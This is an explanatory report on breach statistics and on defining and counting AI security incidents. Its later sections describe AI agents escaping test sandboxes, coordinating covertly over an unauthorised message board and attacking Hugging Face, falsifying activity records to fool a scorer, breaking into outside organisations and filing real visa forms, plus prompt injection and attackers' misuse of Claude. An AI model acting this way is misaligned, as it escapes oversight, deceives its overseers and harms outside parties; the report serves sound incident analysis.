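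The SEC's final rule of 2023 requires public companies to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. As background, the SEC cites estimates that put the national cost of cyber incidents as high as trillions of dollars a year, and a White House economists' estimate of $57 billion to $109 billion for 2016. It gives one sentence to IBM's average cost for an American breach, $9.44 million. The two national estimates differ more than tenfold, but the SEC didn't have to choose between them because its argument depended on neither.

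The SEC used evidence other than IBM's average to show the benefit to investors, so the case for the rule would have been the same if that average had been half as large. One study found that share prices fell by 0.84%, relative to comparable companies, in the three days after a cyberattack was announced, an average loss of $495 million. Data for 2021 showed that companies took an average of 80 days to disclose a breach after discovering it. The SEC admitted that it couldn't estimate how much the rule would improve the pricing of shares.

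Breach statistics were more prominent in the public defence of the rule. In *Improving the Quality of Cybersecurity Risk Management Disclosures*, Lizárraga (2023) cited "eye-opening" numbers to explain a vote for the rule. Besides the $9.44 million, the commissioner said that 83% of organisations had more than one breach in 2022, and that breaches had risen 600% in a decade, from 28 to 188.

These numbers can't all describe the same companies. About 7,300 operating companies file the SEC's domestic forms. If 83% of them had at least two breaches in a year, they would have had more than 12,000 breaches, not 188. Companies keep some breaches quiet, but the 83% probably comes from IBM's 2022 study, whose 550 participants had all suffered a breach. The 600% refers to breaches that public companies disclosed, and the SEC notes that disclosure became more frequent after it issued guidance in 2011.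 Cooley PubCo (2023), a law-firm blog, then repeated the "stunning statistics" but changed "organizations" to "companies".

The commissioners voted three to two to adopt the rule. In dissent, Peirce (2023) objected that the SEC had mostly failed to quantify the rule's costs, which one outside estimate put at up to $523 million initially and $308 million a year afterwards. IBM's average couldn't settle that dispute because it measures the cost of a breach, and the commissioners disagreed about the cost of disclosing one.

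### The health department's break-even test

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used IBM's figures to calculate how much harm a proposed rule would have to prevent to cover its cost. *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025) proposes stricter security for electronic health records, including multifactor authentication and regular penetration tests. The rule would cost healthcare organisations and their contractors about $2.25 billion a year. HHS chose this method because it considered cyberattacks too unpredictable for an ordinary estimate of savings.

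HHS divided that sum by a cost per patient record and then by a cost per breach, both derived from IBM's reports. It compared the results with years with many breaches and years with fewer.

| Cost used | Reduction needed | Share in high years | Share in low years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $498 per record | 4.5 million fewer people affected | 7% | 16% |
| $11.1 million per breach | 202 fewer large breaches | 30% | 59% |

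(The 59% appears to assume a lower cost per breach, of about $8.7 million.)

A rule that must prevent 7% of the harm is much easier to justify than one that must prevent 59%. The thresholds differ because the two cost estimates are inconsistent. In high years, the average large breach affected about 96,000 people. At $498 each, it would cost $48 million, more than four times the $11.1 million in the second row. The first row applies a per-record average to very large breaches, which IBM advises against. The second has the opposite weakness because IBM's average leaves out the largest breaches, while HHS's totals include them. The true threshold may lie between the two.

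HHS also added up the savings that IBM associates with five factors, including encryption, staff training and penetration testing, and concluded that the proposals would cut the cost of a large breach by 23.6%. This assumes that the savings don't overlap, but a hospital that encrypts its records probably trains its staff too. Even if the 23.6% is right, it falls short of the 30% needed in high years, so the rule would also have to prevent about 9% of large breaches. The test leaves out employers that sponsor health plans, because HHS had no breach data for them. HHS estimated their first-year costs at $4.66 billion, about as much as everyone else's combined.

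IBM's figures mattered more at HHS than at the SEC, but they don't seem to have determined the decision. HHS based its case on its investigators' findings and on breaches that organisations had reported to it. The number of large breaches reported rose from 302 in 2018 to 725 in 2023. HHS proposed the same rule whether the threshold was 7% or 59%. It also quoted the DBIR's finding that phishing featured in 36% of breaches, but declined to propose a separate standard for email security because it thought the other measures already covered the problem.

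More than 100 hospital systems and provider associations have asked HHS to withdraw the proposal, according to Compliancy Group, which sells compliance services. Meanwhile, advisers have been raising the costs of breaches and security with management. Baldwin's *NPRM Proposes Significant Modifications to HIPAA's Security Rule*, written for clients, puts the average cost of a healthcare breach at almost $10.1 million, and the law firm Manatt titled its briefing *Your IT Security Budget May Need to Increase*. A final rule would affect budgets more directly than any breach report, because hospitals would have to comply.

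### Is a biased benchmark better than none?

Defenders of these reports can reply that boards and regulators have to make decisions even when the data are poor. Without a common benchmark, they might rely on the latest headline or a salesman's anecdote. When everyone uses the same published figure, critics can examine it, and if its bias stays roughly constant, it still allows some comparison between years. A doubtful number is also useful in a break-even test, which shows how wrong the number could be before the conclusion changed. Readers can see the weakness in HHS's estimate only because HHS published both versions.

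This reply is convincing when a company is deciding what to check first. Starting with software updates and passwords would be a mistake only if the DBIR's sample were very badly skewed. But companies that all take their priorities from one report will tend to neglect the same things, such as thefts that nobody detects.

The argument that an imperfect figure is better than none is weaker for sums of money, because companies can usually get a figure elsewhere. A manufacturer knows what a day's lost production costs and can ask a forensic firm for its rates. It can't work out from its own accounts how likely a breach is, and neither the DBIR nor IBM's study measures that.

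## What do the 2026 breach reports show about AI?

Verizon's main AI findings for 2026 come from an AI company's records of people it caught misusing its model and from software that monitors employees' work computers, not from the 22,000 breaches in its database. IBM asked breached organisations about AI directly, so its figures describe breaches, but they depend on what the victims noticed.

### What attackers asked Claude to do

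Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups who had used Claude for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic had taken action against all of them for breaking its rules. It classified their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of known attack techniques, such as extracting stored passwords from a computer's memory.

The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few asked about 40 or 50. Some asked Claude to write code, while others had it carry out the techniques. The figures don't show whether any of this worked, so someone who asked about 15 techniques and never broke into anything counts the same as someone who used all 15 against a hospital. Anthropic also rated how dangerous each attacker was, and put fewer than 1%, or seven at most, in its top two categories.

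These 793 aren't a representative sample of attackers. Anthropic has no records of people who used another company's model or ran a freely available one on their own machines, and it may have missed the most careful Claude users. The data also can't show what share of attackers use AI, because all 793 did.

Verizon then tested whether AI was helping attackers use unusual techniques. For each technique, it counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools used it. The median across 9,897 observations was 55. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one known program or tool, or by none. Verizon concluded that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

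This is good evidence about which techniques attackers chose, but weaker evidence about how dangerous AI makes them. Verizon could count only techniques in the catalogue, so the "rare" ones are uncommon but already known. The measure also leaves out how attackers combine techniques. If an AI agent scanned a network, stole a password and copied a database within ten minutes, all three steps would count as ordinary, even if a human intruder would have needed days. Verizon says the more novel cases involve linking several stages of an attack or letting an agent choose the targets.

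Of the techniques attackers sought AI help with to get into systems, 44% involved phishing. Yet phishing was the first step in 16% of breaches, the same share as the year before. Verizon suggests that AI may not be making phishing more successful against the organisations in its data, though it may be helping criminals defraud private individuals, whom the DBIR leaves out. That is plausible, but the number of successful phishing attacks could still have risen if other kinds of breach also increased.

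### How 31% became an AI figure

Another 32% of the techniques for getting in involved exploiting software flaws. That is a share of the help attackers sought from Claude, so it isn't comparable to Verizon's best-known finding of the year, that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw. Verizon's figure covers breaches whether or not the attacker used AI. Neither figure shows how many breaches involved a flaw that AI helped to exploit, and Verizon doesn't claim to know.

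Several publishers claimed otherwise in their headlines. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) carried the headline "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, cited Hackread and repeated the claim in the title of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), but its text describes the 31% correctly. Healthcare Innovation published *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* (2026), and CGTN used a Reuters story for *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, report says* (2026).

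Verizon's own publicity made the mistake easy to make. Its press release says that 31% of breaches "start with vulnerability exploitation in an AI world", and then that attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. It also mentions that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" are in the news, and CGTN's opening sentence uses that phrase for the flaws behind the breaches.

Many of the flaws that attackers exploit are too old for AI to have played much part in finding them. Verizon looked at 991 flaws that attackers had recently tried to exploit. Nearly half came under attack almost every day, and 80% of those had entered the public register of vulnerabilities before 2024. Attackers may still have used AI to write the code that exploits them. To measure that, investigators would need to know how the attacker prepared, and Verizon questions whether a victim could tell that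 an attacker had used AI.

### Employees who use AI at work

Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on their work devices (at least once every 15 days), up from 15% a year earlier. This figure includes tools that the employer has approved. However, the summary at the top of Verizon's press release says that use of unapproved AI tripled to 45%, and Hackread repeated this.

A closer measure of shadow AI is the share of AI users who log in on work devices with an account that isn't their employer's. That share fell from 72% to 67%. If the same shares apply to regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly used AI this way, up from about 11%. So shadow AI may well have nearly tripled, but to a lower level than the press release says.

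Verizon also has data from software that detects company information going where it shouldn't. AI services were the third most common destination when employees broke the rules without malicious intent, and AI services' share of these events quadrupled from the previous year. Among 858,440 events involving AI tools, source code was the most common material, and 3.2% involved research or technical documents. Each event is a policy violation but not necessarily a breach.

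### What IBM counted

IBM's percentages have different bases, so it helps to convert them into approximate numbers of organisations.

| IBM's 2026 finding | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious breaches in which the attacker used AI | 25% | 83 of 331 |
| Organisations that reported an attack on an AI model or application | 21% | 126 of 602 |
| Those attacked that lacked proper AI access controls | 92% | 116 of 126 |
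| Organisations that reported an incident involving shadow AI | 43% | 259 of 602 |

The one-in-four figure from IBM (2026) covers only malicious breaches, not those caused by mistakes or technical failures. Malicious attacks made up 55% of the breaches in the study, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), so attackers used AI in about 14% of all breaches. AI-enabled breaches cost $6 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) mistakenly gives $6 million as the average for all breaches.

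IBM says the AI-enabled share rose by 56%, which matches an increase from 16% to 25%. But in the previous year's press release, IBM (2025) described the 16% as a share of all breaches studied, not just malicious ones. If that was accurate, the comparable share fell from 16% to about 14%. IBM may have worded the earlier figure loosely, but the press releases don't make clear whether it did.

Victims also had to judge whether the attacker had used AI, and another 11% couldn't tell, according to Emerging Europe. Deepfakes and impersonation made up 45% of the AI-driven attacks that victims reported, AI-enabled malware 19%, and AI-written phishing or other messages 17%. Victims probably recognise some of these more easily than others. A finance director knows that the voice on a recorded call belongs to an impostor, but a well-written phishing email could come from a model or a human criminal.

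Emerging Europe reports the 43% figure for shadow AI from IBM's full study, though IBM's press release omits it. *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* (Callahan, 2026) describes it as a share of all security breaches. It is probably a share of organisations, as the equivalent 20% figure was in IBM's 2025 press release. Only 49% of the shadow AI incidents led to data being lost or compromised, so about half wouldn't count as breaches under Verizon's definition. The figure is close to Verizon's 45% only by coincidence, since Verizon counted employees who use AI and IBM counted organisations that had a shadow AI incident.

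The share of organisations reporting attacks on their AI systems rose from 13% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. Another 8% in 2025 didn't know whether their AI had been attacked, a share as large as the whole increase. The rise could therefore reflect more attacks or better detection. IBM calls these events breaches, though only 60% of the 2025 cases led to compromised data.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) also reports the average cost of different types of attack. The most expensive was model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers. It cost $6.07 million on average, followed by prompt injection at $5.89 million. The two most common types each affected 27% of the organisations attacked, or about 34. The averages for model inversion and prompt injection come from even fewer cases, so one very costly incident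 could change their order.

### Does a lack of access controls lead to attacks?

IBM reports that 92% of the organisations whose AI was attacked lacked proper access controls for it, such as limits on who can use a model or change its settings, compared with 97% in 2025. These percentages are less conclusive than they sound because they come from small groups and there is no comparison with organisations that were not attacked.

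In 2025, 13% of 600 organisations is 78, and 97% of 78 is about 76. The usual formula for a margin of error works badly when a share is this close to 100%, and here would give an upper limit above 100%. The Wilson interval avoids that problem. For a share *p* among *n* cases, it is

(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) / (1 + z²/*n*)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 76 out of 78, the interval runs from about 91% to 99%. With 116 out of 126, the 2026 interval runs from about 86% to 96%. The fall from 97% to 92% could easily be chance. And because IBM didn't choose its organisations at random, the real uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest.

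Even an exact 92% wouldn't show that missing controls raise the risk of an attack, because that also depends on how many organisations lack controls in general. Suppose attackers hit the AI systems of 100 out of 1,000 firms, and 92 of those 100 lacked controls. The relative risk is the attack rate among firms without controls divided by the rate among firms with them.

| Firms without controls, out of 1,000 | Attack rate without controls | Attack rate with controls | Relative risk |
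|---|---|---|---|
| 920 (92%) | 92 of 920, or 10% | 8 of 80, or 10% | 1 |
| 800 (80%) | 92 of 800, or 11.5% | 8 of 200, or 4% | 2.9 |
| 600 (60%) | 92 of 600, or 15.3% | 8 of 400, or 2% | 7.7 |

If 92% of all firms lack controls, victims lack them at the same rate as other firms, but if the share is 80%, firms without controls are almost three times as likely to be attacked.

In IBM's article, only 40% of the organisations studied reported using access controls on AI models and data. About 60% therefore did not, which matches the last row of the table and gives a rough relative risk of 7.7. However, all of these organisations had suffered a breach of some kind, so the 60% may not apply to firms in general. The estimate also depends on only about ten victims that had proper controls, and managers may be more inclined to call their controls inadequate just after an attack on their AI. If ten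 more victims had actually had proper controls, the relative risk would roughly halve. It is reasonable to think that access controls help, but the 92% alone is poor evidence that they do.

### Does AI make breaches more expensive?

*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) reports that incidents involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, compared with $4.70 million for those without it. Neither figure appears in IBM's press release or its article on AI. Joos also reports an average of $6.04 million for attacks in which the attackers used AI and $5.03 million for those in which they didn't. The difference between these two averages matches the extra cost of about $1 million that IBM publicises.

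The $5.33 million average seems to cover a very wide group of breaches. If every breach falls into one group or the other, about 46% must have involved AI for the two averages to combine into the overall $4.99 million. Attackers who used AI account for about 14% of breaches, and attacks on AI systems affected 21% of organisations. Even with no overlap, these add up to only 35%, so the group probably includes shadow AI incidents as well.

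In IBM's study, breaches involving AI-driven attacks cost an average of $1 million more than others. IBM describes the attacks as "adding" that amount, but the study shows only a correlation. Financial firms and energy companies reported the highest concentration of AI-driven attacks, and breaches at financial firms cost $6.3 million on average. Suppose a breach costs $6.3 million in finance and $4.7 million elsewhere, whether or not the attackers use AI. If financial firms suffered 60% of the AI-driven attacks and 20% of the others, the average breach would cost $5.66 million with AI and $5.02 million without it. The $640,000 gap would come entirely from the difference between industries. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of industry, IBM would need to compare similar companies suffering similar attacks.

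### Data from before the summer of 2026

Verizon's incident data end in October 2025, and Anthropic's records and IBM's breach data end in February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. As CGTN points out, the DBIR contains no data from Mythos, although Verizon is among the organisations allowed to use it for defence. Verizon's analysts wrote their discussion of AI and software flaws in February and had to update it before publication in May. They admit that the pace of change is a challenge for an annual report.

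IBM contacted its participants again in May, and 456 of the 602 organisations replied. But the follow-up findings it has published cover companies' awareness of the new models and their plans in response, not new incidents. If both publishers keep to their usual schedules, the AI agent incidents of mid-2026 can't appear in the DBIR until about May 2027, or in IBM's study until about July 2027.

### Tool, target and source

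The two reports cover attackers' use of AI better than AI's other roles. Verizon has evidence of what some attackers requested from AI, and IBM of what some victims believed had happened. Nobody has matched the requests to the breaches, so it is unknown how often an attacker's use of AI leads to a successful attack.

Only IBM gives a headline figure for AI as a target, based on about 126 organisations. The figures for shadow AI are among the largest in either report, but they mostly concern employees sharing data with AI services, for example by pasting source code into a chatbot. In such cases, nobody has attacked the AI or used it in an attack, and it hasn't acted on its own.

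None of the headline figures covers breaches in which AI itself is the source, and IBM's categories have no obvious place for them. IBM's main AI categories cover attackers who use AI, attacks on AI systems, and AI tools that the employer hasn't approved. If a company's approved AI agent copied customer records to an outside server without anyone telling it to, the incident would fit none of these categories.

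## What counts as one AI security incident?

Anyone who counts AI incidents has to decide which events qualify and how much activity makes up one incident. Verizon's contributors can work from a single definition of a breach and a single vocabulary. But legislators, government agencies and database editors have written at least half a dozen definitions of an AI incident, and an event that qualifies under one may not qualify under another.

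### Definitions based on harm

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases that come mostly from news reports, uses the broadest definition. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the definition covers alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". An event can therefore qualify before anyone has proved that harm occurred or that AI caused it.

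The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, counts an event as an incident only if harm has happened. The development, use or malfunction of an AI system must have led, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four results:

- injury or damage to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
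- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD distinguishes incidents from hazards, its term for what *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) calls "potential dangers". Its public monitor tracks both together, so the combined total overstates the number of harmful events.

The European Union's AI Act defines a *serious incident* with a similar list but higher thresholds. Harm to health, property or the environment has to be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible. A delivery robot scratching a parked car would meet the OECD's definition but not the AI Act's. Breaking EU laws that protect fundamental rights is the one item on the list with no minimum severity.

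California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced ("frontier") models, uses a still narrower term, the *critical safety incident*. Three of its four kinds require actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Stealing and selling a model's weights wouldn't qualify if nobody was hurt.

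The fourth kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind requires no injury, and deception during tests designed to provoke it doesn't count. New York's lawmakers have adopted California's definition. An earlier version of their bill required death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

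### Source, target and near-miss

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits, whether or not they cause harm. The limits can be implicit. If a manager asks an agent to tidy a folder of invoices and it emails the customers, it has broken a limit even if the manager never forbade the emails.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the incident, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. Stealing a model from a company's server is a cybersecurity incident but not a control incident, because the model did not cause the theft.

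Prompt injection counts as a cybersecurity incident under this distinction, because the agent is following an adversary's instruction. The agencies treat a backdoor planted in a model the same way. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of incident call for different investigations. After a prompt injection, the security team needs to find out who wrote the text and how it reached the assistant. A control incident has no attacker, so the team has to examine the agent, its training and its permissions.

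Some incidents will involve both an attacker's instructions and actions the assistant takes on its own. Suppose an injected instruction tells an assistant to forward one file. The assistant forwards it and then deletes the log entry, which nobody told it to do. Investigators could tell which action the attacker directed only if they had a record of everything the assistant read.

A control near-miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, engineers might discover that a supposedly sealed test environment had been connected to the internet for a week, although none of the agents inside had used the connection. A control near-miss differs from "near harm" in the AI Incident Database, which depends on how close an event came to hurting someone or damaging something. If an agent escapes from a test environment and does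 no damage outside, it has caused a full control incident but, at most, near harm.

### Four cases

The first two cases are hypothetical. In one, an employee of a software firm pastes source code into a chatbot that the firm hasn't approved, hoping to find a bug. In the other, an outsider sends a company's AI assistant an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant replies with customers' personal details.

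The third is the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in internal tests of hacking ability got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, where they obtained limited private data. OpenAI says the attack didn't affect its customers' data. It calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

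In the fourth case, an Anthropic model sent 20 visa applications to the US State Department through its public online form during testing. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a department official who said the model sent one in May 2026 and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the official said no system had been compromised. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) adds that the applications were incomplete and that the agents submitted them after practice environments failed to load.

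Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of its four categories, but doesn't name the organisations involved. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, called Anthropic's incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems".

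The table applies six definitions, as worded, to the four cases. The sixth is the definition of a cybersecurity incident in US federal law.

| Definition | Code pasted into chatbot | Leak by prompt injection | Hugging Face attack | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Arguable | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| OECD incident | Unlikely | Probably | Probably | No, but perhaps a hazard |
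| EU serious incident | No | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | No | No | Arguable | No |
| Control incident | No | Not primarily | Yes | Probably |
| US cybersecurity incident | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable |

The pasted code clearly qualifies as an incident only under the federal definition, which includes violations of a company's acceptable-use policy. Under that definition, the 858,440 policy violations involving AI tools that Verizon reported would also count, and they would outnumber the 31,000 incidents in its main database by more than 27 to one.

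The leak of customers' details could be a serious incident under the AI Act if it broke EU privacy law. If the assistant had leaked a price list instead, that argument would not apply, even though the attacker's method and the assistant's mistake would be the same.

The Hugging Face attack is the hardest to classify under SB 53. Nobody died or was injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), for which the researchers spent six days at OpenAI, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the activity records it evaluated. That looks like deception, but whenever agents wrote down a reason for tampering with records, it was to fool an automated scorer, not people. Lawyers would also have to argue about whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic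 risk.

Whether the visa applications count as a control incident depends on the meaning of "significant" and "uninstructed" in the agencies' definition. The model may have been told to complete a form on a practice site and mistakenly used the real one, but using the real site would still exceed the intended scope of the task. Anthropic assessed the impact as minimal, which could support an argument that the action wasn't significant, but 20 false applications to a government department are hard to call trivial.

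### How many incidents was the Hugging Face attack?

People who agree that the Hugging Face attack qualifies could still count it as one incident or as about 700, one for each agent that took part. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion, but these are events only in the loosest technical sense, and nobody would call each one an incident.

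The main reason to count one incident is that the agents worked together against the same company. Hugging Face had a single intrusion to contain, and a regulator would gain nothing from 700 notices about it. But each of the 700 agents took part separately, and a safeguard could have stopped any of them. A developer that wants to know how often its model joins an attack needs to count both the agents that joined and those that didn't.

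The 700 are still much weaker evidence than 700 separate attacks would be, because the agents influenced one another. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly joined in. Statisticians adjust for such clustering by dividing the number of observations by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the size of the cluster and ρ is the correlation between its members, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). If ρ were 0.9, the divisor for 700 agents would be about 630, and together they would provide about as much information as 1.1 independent agents. With a ρ of 0.1, they would be worth about ten. Treating them as 700 independent cases would give a far too narrow margin of error.

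Counting by agent also makes the word "uninstructed" hard to apply. OpenAI describes one agent that paused to consider whether to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. If the second agent counts as an adversary, the first was following instructions and may not have caused a control incident. The problem goes away if the agents count as one group, since nobody outside the group told it to attack.

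It is also unclear when the incident began and ended. The first unauthorised message dates from 12 May. Agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. The company rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing before the leaders of that response knew about the message board. Agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July, attacked Hugging Face over the following days, and got further into OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July. This could be one incident lasting about ten weeks, or three incidents, with the first and last inside OpenAI and the second at Hugging Face. Sidhu and colleagues list where an AI incident begins and ends among the field's open problems.

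### One flaw in a thousand deployments

Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count a failure that recurs across many deployments of the same model. Suppose 1,000 online shops use an AI assistant with the same faulty plug-in. In one month, two unconnected attackers exploit the fault and steal data from 40 of the shops, in 90 conversations.

The AI Incident Database might list all of this once. The rule on its page for *Incident 1633* is to group cases with the same causes, harms and AI system as "variants" of the first one reported. Verizon's database, which records each victim's industry and size, would probably gain 40 breaches. The other 960 shops had the fault but suffered no theft, so they count toward exposure. If a researcher had found the fault before any attacker, there would have been 1,000 vulnerable deployments and no incidents.

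| Unit of count | Faulty plug-in | Hugging Face attack | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 2 | 1, or perhaps 3 | Authorities and investigators |
| Victim | 40 | At least 3 | Insurers and boards |
| Root cause | 1 | 1 to 4, or more | Engineers and standards bodies |
| Run | 90 | About 700 | Developers and testers |

An authority that receives reports wants one file for each event, so that it can send one team and avoid duplicates. But two people can disagree about what belongs to a single event.

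Counting each victim separately better reflects how losses arise. The Hugging Face attack affected at least three organisations: Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a customer of the cloud company Modal whose application an agent took over. An insurer expects separate claims from separate policyholders, and a board wants to know how many companies like its own have been affected. But the insurer also needs to know the cause of each claim, because one faulty plug-in may lead to 40 claims in the same week.

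The number of root causes matters most to the people who repair the system. One update to the plug-in protects all 1,000 shops, whether the attackers had reached four of them or 400. But investigators often disagree about causes or find several. OpenAI names four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the Hugging Face attack, including agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks and their readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also found weaknesses in its safeguards. An analyst could count all of these as one cause, a failure to contain the agents, or count each separately.

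Runs are the natural unit for comparing two versions of a model, because the developer usually knows how many it made and can calculate an incident rate. However, a run can last minutes or days, and a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to break a rule.

### A dozen incidents or tens of thousands

The AI Incident Database lists a July 2026 event at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, as a single incident. Two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). One incident, nine runs and 19 actions are all defensible counts, but only the count of runs has a denominator, which gives a rate of 21% for Mythos 5.

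The same case also shows that a test of harm can be hard to apply. According to the database's description, nobody identified any resulting real-world harm, yet the entry lists software developers among those harmed. Anthropic says that the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that some of the attempts to compromise outside systems failed.

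Anthropic found a much smaller number when it searched its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three break-ins at outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found the same four break-ins and no others as severe.

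The first scan's rate was three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, while the second's was four in 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second scan covered many tasks unrelated to hacking, which added a great many transcripts but hardly any incidents, so the lower rate doesn't mean that Claude became safer. The total of four also depends on where Anthropic set the severity threshold. A month later, it published the group of less severe cases that includes forms submitted on real websites.

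One of the four incidents spanned four separate runs, in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company's website, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. If each of the other three incidents involved at least one run, there were at least seven runs in all. The four incidents could also count as one by cause, because all of them occurred in tests built by the same partner, where a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the internet. One entry in the OECD's monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers break-ins at three organisations.

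Mills (2026) reported a far larger number in *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September. Citing unnamed sources, Mills wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which the companies' most advanced models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping from test environments. The total included unsuccessful attempts. Some of the tests resembled red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents weren't known to have caused harm outside the companies.

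Counting only separately reported episodes that involved outsiders might give a total of about a dozen for 2026. These would include the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's four break-ins, the British tests, the visa applications and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia's police. The AI Incident Database adds a Meta model that exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mills mentions three more involving OpenAI's agents: a leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users, a breach of an Australian government website, and attempts to hack other sites, including US government sites.

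The counts of a dozen and tens of thousands are consistent. Companies make hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, Mills explains, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces a large total. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments, where escaping was the only way to complete the task. At that rate, a developer that made a million such runs would record 15,000 attempts, and one that made 10,000 would record 150. If the public compared the raw totals, the developer that tested more would look 100 times worse, even though both models misbehaved at the same rate.

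The agencies' definition would exclude some of the tens of thousands of cases in the Axios figure. An escape isn't a control incident if a tester told the model to escape, but it counts as uninstructed if the tester only gave the model a task that it couldn't finish without escaping. An attempt that the environment blocks may be only a near-miss. Nobody has published a breakdown of the total by these distinctions, so readers can't tell from the Axios figure how many control incidents there were.

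A more precise question avoids some of this confusion. Mengesha and colleagues propose a template for monitoring AI incidents: among a given group with a given opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur in a given period? For agents, the question might be: in how many 2026 test runs with internet access did an agent enter an outsider's system without permission? This wording makes the run the unit of counting, excludes failed attempts, and leaves runs without internet access out of the denominator.

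Their example concerns conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries covered two conversations, but the 2025 entries covered somewhere between 10,014 and 110,025, because some described a single person and others drew on reports about large numbers of users. Entries therefore rose sixfold, while the conversations they covered rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither increase measures the change in risk, since both also depend on what people reported and how much they used chatbots.

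### One definition or several

A shared definition would let contributors pool their cases, which they can't do if one counts attempts and another counts only successful attacks. Legal definitions also determine companies' duties, so differences between countries cause what Sidhu and colleagues call "genuine friction" and eventually have to be reconciled. The OECD intends its definition to serve as a global benchmark.

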